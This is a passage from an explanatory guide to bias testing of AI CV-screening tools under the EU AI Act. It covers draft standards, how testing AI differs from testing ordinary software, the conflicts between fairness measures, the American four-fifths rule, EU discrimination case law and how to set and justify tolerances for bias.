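One entry in the CV tool's profile might concern sex, with the risk that the tool overlooks qualified women because it penalises gaps in employment. The provider chooses to measure the difference between women and men in true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the system marks as qualified, because it is concerned about qualified applicants missing interviews. It sets the tolerance at five percentage points, and the head of product signs and dates the entry before the test begins.

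The justification matters because measures conflict, as the draft acknowledges. Napolitano gives an example with two groups of 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified in one group and 20 in the other. A tool that finds 80% of the qualified people in each group treats qualified applicants equally. But if it recommends nobody else, it recommends 40 people from one group and 16 from the other, and a provider comparing selection rates would record a large bias. The profile requires the provider to choose a measure before it knows which one makes the tool look better, though this does not resolve the conflict.

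The draft also requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable, and a failure to find bias is not enough. Suppose the provider tests the CV tool on 40 qualified men and 40 qualified women and finds a gap of three points, within the tolerance of five. With so few people, the true gap could easily be closer to 20 points. The tool would pass if it were presumed fair until someone proved otherwise, but it should not pass under the draft, and the provider has to collect more data or accept that it has no result. This would close the loophole that Article 9 leaves by setting no confidence level.

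Testing both the data and the system's outputs is mandatory. The Act only implies a duty to compare outputs between groups, so an explicit requirement in a cited standard would strengthen the case that this duty exists.

The draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes. In the running example, the data are the 50,000 past applications, the outputs are the scores and recommendations, and the outcomes are the interviews and jobs that people actually get. These can differ. For example, the tool might recommend equal shares of men and women but place most of the men near the top of the list, and a busy recruiter might read only the first ten names. A test of the recommendations would then find no gap, even if nearly all the interviews went to men. A practical argument for the weaker rule is that the employer holds the hiring records and the provider may have no right to see them. But the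 harm the Act is concerned with occurs in the outcomes, and the lack of a requirement to test them is the draft's most obvious weakness.

The standard's scope may also be too narrow. DIN's abstract refers to bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Suppose an employer asks for five years of unbroken experience, and the provider builds that rule into the tool. The rule disadvantages women who have taken time out to raise children, but on a literal reading the standard might not cover it, because both companies wanted it. Equality law can, since indirect discrimination does not require intent to discriminate. A careful provider would test the effects of such rules anyway.

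### Who decides what is fair

Under the draft, the provider still chooses the measure and the tolerance. A company that set and documented a tolerance of 15 points before the test, and gave reasons for it, would have followed the procedure. An authority could still reject the reasons as inadequate, but the presumption of conformity may make that harder once the Commission cites the standard.

Critics object both to this freedom and to how the standards are made. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns for openness in standard-setting, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards because they are part of EU law, and that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes and working papers, and to make consultants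 name their clients. When the group had earlier asked for the affiliations and minutes, the Commission replied that it did not hold them.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote, and that it can refuse to cite a poor standard. It also said that it may not interfere in a draft's technical content as long as the draft meets the legal objectives. For bias, technical content is hard to separate from legal objectives. Whether to make tests of hiring outcomes compulsory seems technical, for example, but the choice also affects how much protection applicants get.

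The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman accepts that the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encourages it to press those bodies for more transparency and makes a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), is best read as advice rather than a finding of fault. The framework may also change, as the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 regulation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

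More transparency would not remove the dilemma described in *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025). Standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer contested moral questions themselves, but if they wait for all the interested parties to agree, they may wait forever. Davis and Schmidt also warn that a vague standard gives little guidance, while a prescriptive one cannot suit every kind of system. They concede that criticising lawmakers for handing over these questions is easier than finding a better arrangement.

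The main argument for letting providers set the limits is that limits need to fit each use. prEN 18228 takes the same approach to risk in general by requiring providers to establish objective criteria for what is acceptable, according to *AI Risk Management*, a summary by the Greek standards body ELOT. A single limit for all systems would be too strict for some and useless for others. For example, if a tool recommends 60% of men and 55% of women, the gap is five points and women do nearly as well as men. If it recommends 6% of men and 1% of women, the gap is still five points, but men are six times as likely to be recommended.

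This is a good argument against a single number, but it doesn't justify letting each provider set its own limit in private. A standard could give different limits for hiring, credit and education, or an authority could approve the provider's choice in advance. Publishing the bias profile would be a smaller step. Napolitano objects that only the provider and the authorities currently see it, and that most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance without an outside audit.

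She draws a comparison with Facebook's job advertisements. An investigation by the campaign group Global Witness found that in France the platform showed women 93% of the advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. The French equality regulator ruled in October 2025 that this was discriminatory, which Meta disputes. The case began because an outside group investigated. An applicant rejected by a CV tool has no right to know in advance which measure of fairness the provider chose or how large a gap it would accept, and so has little basis for deciding whether to complain.

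## How testing an AI system differs from ordinary software testing

A conventional software test consists of a specification, an input, an expected output, and a pass or fail result. Much of the CV tool is ordinary code that testers can check this way. Suppose the specification sets a midnight deadline on the closing date. A tester submits one application at 23:59 and another at 00:01, and expects the tool to accept the first and refuse the second. If it accepts both, the code has a defect. A programmer finds and corrects the faulty line, then repeats the test.

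The scoring model has no comparable specification, because it learnt from past decisions instead of following written rules.

Two international documents set out how the testing profession handles this. The technical report TR 29119-11 (ISO/IEC, 2020) introduces AI to testers who are new to it. TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in November, provides requirements and guidance for applying existing software-testing standards to AI. Neither gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but both are a respectable basis for a test plan.

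### The missing oracle

A test oracle is what a tester uses to judge whether an output is correct. In ordinary testing, this is usually the specification. According to ISO/IEC's 2020 report, the lack of an oracle is the main challenge in testing AI systems. Suppose the CV tool gives a nurse with nine years' experience a score of 74. No document states the right score, and three experienced recruiters might suggest 60, 75 and 85. The test set records whether a recruiter invited her to interview, but that recruiter may have been wrong.

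The *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026), the basis of a professional qualification for testers, suggests several remedies. Testers can ask experts for the expected result, although experts can disagree or make mistakes. They can also accept a range of results, such as any score within ten points of a panel's average. In back-to-back testing, they run a second system on the same CVs and investigate where the two systems disagree.

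The second system should share as few components as possible with the first, because two tools built on the same language model may make the same mistake, and comparing their outputs would then miss it. Using another AI system as the judge carries a similar risk, which is particularly serious in bias testing. If the judge also marks people down for gaps in employment, it will approve the scores that the test should catch.

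The oracle problem is much smaller for facts than for judgements. Anyone can work out that the part-time nurse and teacher has twelve years of experience. A provider can therefore make its tool easier to test by recording intermediate results, such as the years of experience the tool extracts from each CV before it calculates a score. Testers can then check that number like any other output.

### Metamorphic testing

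Metamorphic testing checks how the output changes when the tester changes the input, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. The expected connection between the two changes is called a metamorphic relation.

The simplest relation is that an irrelevant change should have no effect. A tester might move the education section in 1,000 CVs from the end to the beginning without changing the wording. Each score should stay the same. If 80 fall by 15 points, the layout is influencing scores that should depend on qualifications.

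Other relations specify the direction in which the output should change. Suppose a warehouse job requires a forklift licence. The tester adds the licence to CVs that lack one, and each score should rise or stay the same. If any score falls, the tool has a fault, even though nobody knows the correct scores. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts a person's age at death, where smoking more cigarettes should lower the prediction.

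These tests are cheap because no recruiter has to assess the CVs. Ten relations applied to 1,000 CVs produce 10,000 test cases. Paired-input bias tests use the same principle by changing details such as the applicant's first name.

But a relation can be wrong. Adding a doctorate to an application for a junior clerk's post might reasonably lower the score, so someone who knows recruitment should review the relations first. Metamorphic tests also miss errors that affect all scores alike. A tool that gave every applicant 50 points would pass both tests above, which is why the syllabus recommends combining metamorphic tests with other methods.

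### Error rates instead of single errors

A trained model will always make some mistakes, so one wrong output does not show that it is unfit for use. Acceptance has to depend on how often it is wrong. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues give the example of a requirement for 98% accuracy, with a margin of error of four percentage points at a 95% confidence level. The standard formula gives the number of test cases:

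n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.04² = 600.25, rounded up to 601

1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.5 is the accuracy with the greatest uncertainty. The syllabus then requires at least 589 correct results out of 601.

A tool with a true accuracy of 97.5% would reach this pass mark by luck about one time in four. A provider who wants good evidence that the true accuracy is at least 98% needs to set a higher one.

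A single error still deserves investigation. If the tool misjudges one CV with overlapping jobs, the tester can try twenty more like it. If it misjudges nearly all of them, the fault is close to an ordinary software defect, whatever the tool's overall accuracy. It is harder to fix, though, because there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The provider might have to add training examples, change the instructions to the language model or send such CVs to a person for review.

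### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, to find untested code. A learned model runs the same lines of arithmetic on every CV, so testing it with one CV may cover nearly all of the scoring code. Differences in the model's behaviour come from its parameters, so high coverage is almost worthless as evidence that it has been tested well.

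*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage. A neural network is made up of many small computing units, called neurons, that each output a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The result depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

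In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that neuron coverage could expose gaps in a large test set. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cited experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% coverage, and reported that there were still failures to find beyond that point. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier successes probably came from deliberate searches for hostile inputs and owed little to high coverage.

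Harel-Canada and colleagues then generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight image-recognition and driving models. They expected higher coverage to go with more detected failures, but found a strong positive relationship in only 2 of 64 results and a negative one in 33. The tests that raised coverage also tended to look less natural. These are correlations, and the researchers do not call the measure useless, but they advise against making higher coverage the goal. They also point to similar doubts about ordinary code coverage, so it too is a weaker benchmark than many programmers assume.

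The most relevant evidence for a modern CV tool is *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested several coverage measures on language models. Inputs designed to cause errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than harmless variations did. Coverage was better at detecting variety. In 30 of 33 comparisons, it correctly ranked test sets by how well they represented different categories.

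Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide test generation. Random changes to the text produced an error-causing input 15.89% of the time. Adding the original neuron coverage measure raised this to 16.04%, and using three measures together raised it to 20.45%, a real but modest gain for the extra computing. Newer measures have problems too. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, one leading measure violates the basic principle that adding a test should never reduce coverage.

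Neuron coverage is now at best a supplementary check. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues say it can help find parts of a network that the tests never activated, but note that few commercial tools support it and that high coverage does not guarantee good performance on real inputs. A provider who uses another company's model over the internet usually cannot see the neurons. It is more useful to record which kinds of CV, job and applicant the tests include, and in which combinations.

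### Why one run is not enough

An ordinary program normally gives the same output for the same input, and a small scoring model with fixed parameters usually does too. A large language model often does not, because it builds its answer piece by piece and chooses each piece partly at random, according to probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most probable piece, so in theory it gives identical answers each time it receives the same input.

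In practice, a model's answers can still differ at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at this setting and obtained 80 different answers. The computer processes requests from many users in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. The differences disappeared when the company used software that prevents this effect. Anthropic warns customers in its documentation that its models may not give identical results even at temperature zero.

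Sometimes the variation is harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), one model wrote 6 to 11 versions of the same program in each experiment, and every version was correct. The variation was more serious in *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), where four models looked for the faulty lines in programs. Over 13 runs at temperature zero, the lines they named differed in 42% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of programs. For the CV tool, different wording in a summary matters little, but a score that moves across the cut-off can decide whether someone gets an interview.

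Suppose the tool recommends a qualified applicant in 90% of runs and rejects her in 10%. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one rejection in n runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Runs of the same CV | Chance of seeing at least one rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 30 | 96% |

If a hiring tool wrongly rejects the same CV in one run out of ten, a tester who runs it once will probably conclude that the tool handles it correctly. A real applicant also gets only one run, so one in ten applicants with similar CVs would lose the interview by chance. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement of consistent performance.

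How many runs a test needs depends on the system and its settings. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a model refused harmful requests and found that a single run matched the overall result of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Five runs may still be too few for rare failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), estimated failure rates were near zero after a few runs and settled only after a moderate number. A sensible start would be a pilot with, say, 50 CVs and 20 runs of each, to see how much the scores vary.

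The provider should test at the temperature that employers will use. Lowering it just for the test can change the result as well as how much it varies. *GYROval* cites a true-or-false exercise in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected score from two-thirds to three-quarters.

Repeating tests also doesn't replace a larger test set. Running 100 CVs 20 times each measures how consistent the system is, but the 2,000 outputs concern only 100 applicants. Testing how the system treats other applicants requires more CVs.

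The result of a whole test can also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated identical evaluations of AI systems ten times and found that an apparent improvement of three percentage points in one run could be chance. If the CV tool's gap between men and women is six points in one run and four in the next, against a tolerance of five, the provider cannot simply report the second run as a pass. In metamorphic tests, a tester should likewise compare average scores over several runs before attributing a small change in score to the layout of a CV.

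### Retraining can change anything

A programmer who changes the deadline rule can usually find the other code that depends on it and retest that part. Retraining can adjust all of a model's parameters at once, so it may change the score of any CV, even one unlike the new training examples. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues therefore advise treating an updated model as a new system that needs a fresh round of tests.

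Overall accuracy can hide the changes. Suppose the old and new versions of the CV tool each misjudge 500 of 5,000 applicants, so both are 90% accurate. If they share only 300 of those errors, the new version misjudges 200 people whom the old one judged correctly. Most of them might be women returning to work after a career break. The provider can discover this by testing the two versions back to back and examining the CVs on which their decisions differ.

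The same applies when the provider rewrites its instructions to a language model or the supplier replaces the model. A supplier may update a hosted model without any action by the provider, so the provider should use a fixed version where the supplier offers one.

Test data also becomes less informative if developers keep retraining the model until the model passes. The test set then becomes a second validation set, and the provider needs new CVs for the final measurement. Testers can run the midnight-deadline test thousands of times without this problem.

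### What carries over

Most software testing practice still applies. According to the final draft of TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), testers can use the existing standards for test processes, documents and design techniques on AI systems. The draft adds specialist tests for data and models. A company with a competent testing department therefore already has much of what it needs.

Traceability means linking each requirement to the tests that check it, so that gaps in testing are visible. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) broke the Act's obligations into smaller requirements and attached methods of checking each one. Some methods are controls, which examine the organisation's procedures, and others test the system's behaviour. For the CV tool, Article 15 might be linked to the requirement "count overlapping jobs once", which is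 then linked to a test on 300 CVs with overlapping jobs and its dated result.

Version control works as it does for ordinary software but has to cover more than code. To repeat a failed test, the provider needs the same parameters, test data, instructions, temperature and version of any outside model. To investigate the cause of the failure, it also needs a record of the training data.

Boundary-value tests check inputs at and just beside a limit, where programmers easily confuse "more than" with "at least". If the cut-off is 70, the tester runs the code that makes the recommendation with scores of 69, 70 and 71. Independent testers are still just as valuable, because developers who assume that overlapping employment dates are typing errors are unlikely to test for people with two jobs.

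Regression suites, the earlier tests that a team repeats after every change, also remain useful. For the CV tool, the suite would combine exact checks of the ordinary code with thresholds for the model. Testers still need to check the complete system as well as its parts, because a model that scores CVs well by itself will fail in use if the file reader drops every second page.

| Ordinary software | Learned AI system |
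|---|---|
| The specification usually gives the expected output. | Often nobody knows the correct output for a single input, so testers use experts, ranges, comparisons and metamorphic relations. |
| One wrong output shows a defect. | The error rate and its uncertainty determine acceptance, but a cluster of similar errors needs investigation. |
| Code coverage reveals untested code. | Code coverage reveals little about learned behaviour, and neuron coverage is a weak substitute. |
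| One run per input is usually enough. | A language model needs repeated runs on the same input. |
| A change mainly affects the code that depends on it. | Retraining can change any output. |
| Testers can reuse the same tests indefinitely. | A test set loses value if developers use it to choose between versions. |
| A programmer corrects the faulty code. | The provider may have to change the data, the instructions or the design, and then test the whole system again. |
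| Teams rely on traceability, version control, boundary values, independent testers and regression suites. | Teams rely on the same practices, and version control also covers data, parameters and settings. |

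## Choosing the groups, the bias measures and the pass mark

Before it runs a bias test, the provider has to decide which groups to compare, what to measure and how large a difference it will accept. Free software such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn can calculate many bias measures automatically, but two respectable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same CV tool. Before choosing a measure, the provider therefore needs to work out whom the tool could harm and through which kind of error. It records the answers in the bias profile that draft standard prEN 18283 requires.

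### Whom the tool could harm

The EU Charter's list of protected grounds gives the provider a starting point, but it can divide applicants on each ground in many ways. Mittelstadt (2024), in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for the national bodies that promote equality and investigate discrimination, warns that developers often compare groups by one characteristic at a time. That can hide harm to people who share two. Suppose 2,000 people apply, and the CV tool recommends these numbers:

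| | White | Black | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 450 of 900 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 48% |
| Men | 450 of 900 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 51% |
| All | 50% | 45% | |

The tool's recommendation rate is three percentage points lower for women than for men, and five points lower for black applicants than for white applicants. With a tolerance of five points, the tool passes both comparisons. Yet its rate for black women is 20 points lower than for white women and half the rate for black men.

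Age does not divide naturally into two groups, so the provider has to choose the age bands. If the tool marks down people over 55, comparing applicants under 40 with those over 40 will make the effect look smaller than it is.

No provider can test every combination of characteristics, and there is rarely enough data on the smallest groups. Providers can sensibly choose groups by asking how the tool might go wrong. For example, a tool that penalises employment gaps could harm parents, carers and people who have been seriously ill, so women in their thirties and disabled applicants should be among the first groups tested. Under Article 77 of the Act, equality bodies designated by a member state can request the documentation. Mittelstadt advises them to ask the supervisory authority for further tests if a provider has defined its groups too narrowly.

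### Which error does the harm

A CV tool makes a false negative when it rejects a qualified applicant and a false positive when it recommends an unqualified one. Applicants' main concern is whether the tool rejects qualified people in one group more often than in another, because those people lose the chance of a job. A false positive wastes an interview for the employer, but it can also harm applicants when places are scarce. For example, an employer who interviews only ten people may give a qualified woman's place to an unqualified man.

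Other systems have a different balance of harm. When software checks passers-by against a police list, a false positive may lead officers to stop an innocent person. When a system helps doctors decide on risky surgery, both errors can be grave, because a false negative leaves a patient untreated and a false positive leads to an unnecessary operation.

A provider can try to quantify this balance, for example by treating one overlooked applicant as equal to five wasted interviews. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues caution that any such ratio contains a value judgement, because it assumes that one harm can offset the other at a fixed rate.

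### Four requirements and their formulas

The usual measures all come from four counts. True positives (TP) are qualified people the tool recommends, and false negatives (FN) are qualified people it rejects. False positives (FP) are unqualified people it recommends, and true negatives (TN) are unqualified people it rejects.

- Selection rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)
- True positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)
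- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision is the share of recommended people who are qualified. The provider calculates the rates separately for each group and compares them. The table's last column gives the conditions under which Mittelstadt considers each requirement justified.

| Requirement | Usual name | Suitable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Demographic parity | Past data are probably prejudiced and there is no agreed truth to check against, as in hiring and lending |
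| Equal true positive rates | Equal opportunity | The truth is agreed and missed cases do most of the harm, as in cancer screening |
| Equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates | Equalised odds | The truth is agreed and both errors do serious harm, as in risky surgery |
| Equal precision | Predictive parity | The truth is agreed and false alarms do most of the harm, as in police identification |

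Equal accuracy is a weak requirement because accuracy counts every mistake alike. Mittelstadt's example of a suitable use is deciding whether to offer someone left- or right-handed scissors.

The table cannot settle every case. Mittelstadt uses police identification as an example for both equal precision and equal false positive rates, but a system can satisfy one and fail the other. The false positive rate seems the better choice for an innocent passer-by, since it is the chance that the system will flag someone like them.

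Hiring is paired with equal selection rates, although the true positive rate better reflects the harm to applicants. Measuring the true positive rate requires knowing who was qualified. Suppose 300 of 1,000 women were qualified, but recruiters invited only 200 of them, and the provider treats an invitation as proof of being qualified. If the tool finds 160 of those 200 women and none of the other 100 qualified women, its measured true positive rate is 80%, but its real rate is 53%.

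Mittelstadt calls a measure "bias preserving" if it accepts the existing state of affairs as a neutral starting point. Equal true positive rates are bias preserving when past recruiters' decisions define who was qualified. Comparing selection rates avoids this problem because it requires no judgement about who was qualified, but for the same reason it cannot show whether a gap comes from a biased tool or from a real difference between the two groups of applicants. For the CV tool, the true positive rate is the better main measure if independent experts have assessed the test CVs. Otherwise, the provider should rely mainly on selection rates. It makes sense to report both in either case.

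### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. In group A, 500 are qualified, and in group B, 200 are. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the base rates. In each group, the tool recommends 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people recommended | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unqualified people recommended | 50 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
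| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| Precision | 400 of 450 (89%) | 160 of 240 (67%) |
| Accuracy | 85% | 88% |

A provider who compares only true and false positive rates will find no bias, although the groups' selection rates differ by 21 points and their precision by 22 points. Accuracy is slightly higher for group B, which the tool recommends less often, so a provider who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the tool favours that group.

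The conflict follows from the arithmetic. If p is the base rate, then:

selection rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

When A and B have the same error rates, the difference in their selection rates is the difference in their base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Here that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The selection rates are equal only if the base rates are equal or if the tool recommends unqualified people as often as qualified ones, which would make it useless.

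Precision behaves similarly. The number of correct recommendations for each wrong one is:

p / (1 − p) × true positive rate / false positive rate

This gives 8 for group A and 2 for group B. If the groups have the same error rates but different base rates, precision can be equal only if the tool recommends no unqualified people or recommends no qualified people.

The provider could make one measure equal for both groups, but the groups would then differ more on other measures. To recommend 450 people from group B, the tool would have to include at least 250 unqualified ones, since only 200 are qualified. The false positive rate in group B would rise to at least 31%, and precision would fall to 44% or less. To reach 89% precision in group B and still find 160 qualified people, the tool could recommend only 20 unqualified ones. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be four times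 as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

The tool can achieve both equal selection rates and equal precision only if it finds the same number of qualified people in each group, which is at most 200. It would therefore overlook at least 300 of the 500 qualified people in group A. Even a perfect tool would not equalise every measure, because it would recommend 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

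Napolitano concludes that the provider has to choose according to what matters most. The arithmetic supports this, but the base rates also need scrutiny. If group B has fewer "qualified" people because past recruiters undervalued their experience, part of the conflict comes from the labels, and better labels would reduce it.

EU law restricts the use of separate cut-offs for each group. A lower cut-off for women, for example, treats applicants differently because of their sex, which is allowed only within strict limits on positive action.

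### The American four-fifths rule

Many guides to bias testing use a threshold of 80%, which comes from American employment guidelines. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) generally treats a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the worked case, the tool recommends 24% of one group and 45% of the other, a ratio of 53%, so it clearly fails. If the lower rate were 37%, the ratio would be 82% and the tool would pass.

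A failure does not prove unlawful discrimination even in the United States. According to an article in the National Law Review, the employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The article also notes that the guidelines define a selection procedure broadly enough to include AI screening tools.

The ratio has two weaknesses as a pass mark. It doesn't account for sample size, so a tool that recommends five of ten men and three of ten women fails on a difference of two people. It also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a tool passes 99% of men and 90% of women to the next stage, the ratio is 91%, well above the limit. But the tool rejects 10% of women and 1% of men, so women are ten times as likely to be rejected.

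Four federal bodies adopted the guidelines in 1978, but official support for them is weakening. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that their approach conflicts with federal employment discrimination law, and on 31 July the government's personnel office removed references to them from its regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also planned to rescind its part, and that its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Former leaders of the agency argue that Supreme Court decisions contradict the Justice Department's reasoning, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

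The four-fifths rule is not a test in EU law. A European provider may use the ratio as a rough warning sign, but a result of 81% gives it no legal protection, and a result of 79% does not establish a breach.

### What EU discrimination law compares

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as rejecting an applicant because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Mittelstadt expects indirect discrimination to be much more common in AI systems, which often run without data on people's sex or ethnicity.

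A claimant must show that the rule has caused or is likely to cause harm, that the harm falls significantly on a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the effect on others in a similar situation. Intent is irrelevant. The burden of proof then shifts to the other side, usually the employer in a hiring case, who can try to show that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A bias measure can support the comparison between groups, but it cannot establish whether the job requires five years of unbroken experience.

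The law does not set how large the disadvantage must be. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) reviewed the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and found mainly phrases such as "considerably more" and "far greater number". In the few cases with figures, the judges often looked at who made up the disadvantaged group. It was enough for an initial finding of discrimination that women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of that group. An Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion, suggested that 60% would probably be too low.

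These percentages differ from selection rates, and confusing the two can change the conclusion. Suppose group A in the worked case is men and group B is women. The tool rejects 550 men and 760 women, so women make up 58% of those rejected. The claim looks weak by the Advocate General's standard, even though a man is nearly twice as likely as a woman to get a recommendation.

The Court's preferred comparison leads to the opposite conclusion. In *Seymour-Smith*, a case about a British rule that required two years' employment, the Court said the "best approach" was to compare the proportion of men who could meet the requirement with the proportion of women who could. For the CV tool, that means comparing 45% with 24%. Wachter and colleagues call this the Court's "gold standard", though they find that the Court has not applied it consistently. The Court also accepted that a smaller difference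 may count if it persists over a long period, which could matter for software that applies the same scoring rule for years.

The comparison also depends on whom a judge considers to be in a similar situation. An employer might argue for comparing only qualified applicants, which would mean comparing true positive rates, while a claimant might want to compare everyone who applied. Geography can matter as well. The Court rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule covered the whole of Germany. A national court accepted Bavarian figures for a rule that covered only Bavarian civil servants. A provider's average across all its customers may therefore be poor evidence about one employer. The provider should keep the results in a form it can recalculate by employer, job and region.

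Some cases need no statistics. The Court found it self-evident that a preference for job applicants who had done military service disadvantaged women, because only men in Germany had to serve. A CV tool that awarded points for military service could face the same objection even if the overall gap between its results for men and women were small.

### Why fairness cannot be automated

Wachter and colleagues argue that a developer cannot turn EU non-discrimination law into a fixed calculation. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and what evidence to admit, and European law deliberately leaves them that freedom. A developer who builds one measure and one threshold into a system takes over part of the judge's role. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that both bias measures and the Court's reasoning rest on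 value judgements that are often unstated.

The argument is convincing about legal compliance, but a provider must still choose a threshold because the AI Act requires one. The threshold is the provider's own limit on a product risk. A tool can stay within that limit and still discriminate unlawfully, or exceed it when the employer has a good justification.

Wachter and colleagues also see a use for measurement. They point out that a victim of human prejudice may notice a remark or a pattern, but an applicant rejected by software usually has no such sign, so statistics may be the only evidence. They worry that, without a common method, developers will choose the measures that suit them, so they propose that everyone report the same baseline statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and leave its interpretation to the courts.

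This statistic compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose an employer advertises two jobs. The office job attracts 800 women and 200 men, and the tool recommends 20% of each. The warehouse job attracts 200 women and 800 men, and the tool recommends 60% of each. Across both jobs, women make up 60% of the rejected applicants and 35% of the recommended ones. Within each job, the disparity is zero because women make up the same share of rejected and recommended applicants, 80% for the office job and 20% for the warehouse job.

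The provider still has to decide which respects are relevant. If it compares only people with equally long employment gaps, the difference between women and men may disappear, because those gaps cause it. A provider that uses the conditional figure should therefore publish the unconditional one beside it and explain why the factor it controlled for is a fair basis for treating people differently.

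### Setting a defensible tolerance

The law sets no numerical limit, so the provider has to justify its tolerance by the consequences. Percentages are easier to judge when converted into numbers of people. If 20,000 qualified women apply through the CV tool each year and their true positive rate is five percentage points below the men's, 1,000 fewer of them are recommended than would be at the men's rate. A provider that cannot explain why this is acceptable should set a lower limit.

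The available alternatives also matter. A tolerance of five points is hard to defend if the developers have an equally accurate version with a gap of two. Mittelstadt makes a similar point about a skin cancer system that works well on light skin and badly on dark skin. Its maker could describe it as intended for light-skinned patients, or declare a low expected accuracy for dark-skinned ones, and the system would then perform exactly as specified. It would be better to ask whether the maker could have developed a system that works well for both. By the same logic, a provider should not solve a bias problem by declaring that its CV tool is for people with continuous careers.

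A limit on the gap also needs a minimum level of performance for each group. Suppose the tool finds 80% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women. The provider could remove the gap by making the tool overlook more men until both rates were 70%. Mittelstadt calls this "levelling down". No woman would gain an interview, and 10% of the qualified men would lose one. Requiring a true positive rate of at least 78% in every group, as well as a gap of no more than five points, would prevent this.

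If the tool recommends only a few per cent of applicants, the provider should limit the ratio between the groups' recommendation rates as well as the difference.

### Showing that the gap is small enough

Even with a good measure and tolerance, the provider can choose a pass rule that rewards weak evidence. Suppose it tests the tool on 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women and finds 80 of the men and 70 of the women. A conventional significance test starts from the assumption that there is no real difference and rejects it only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. The uncertainty in the gap, its standard error, is:

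√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.061, or 6.1 points

The 95% confidence interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 6.1, or about −2 to 22 points. This is the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. A provider that passes every tool unless the difference is significant would approve this one, with its measured gap of ten points.

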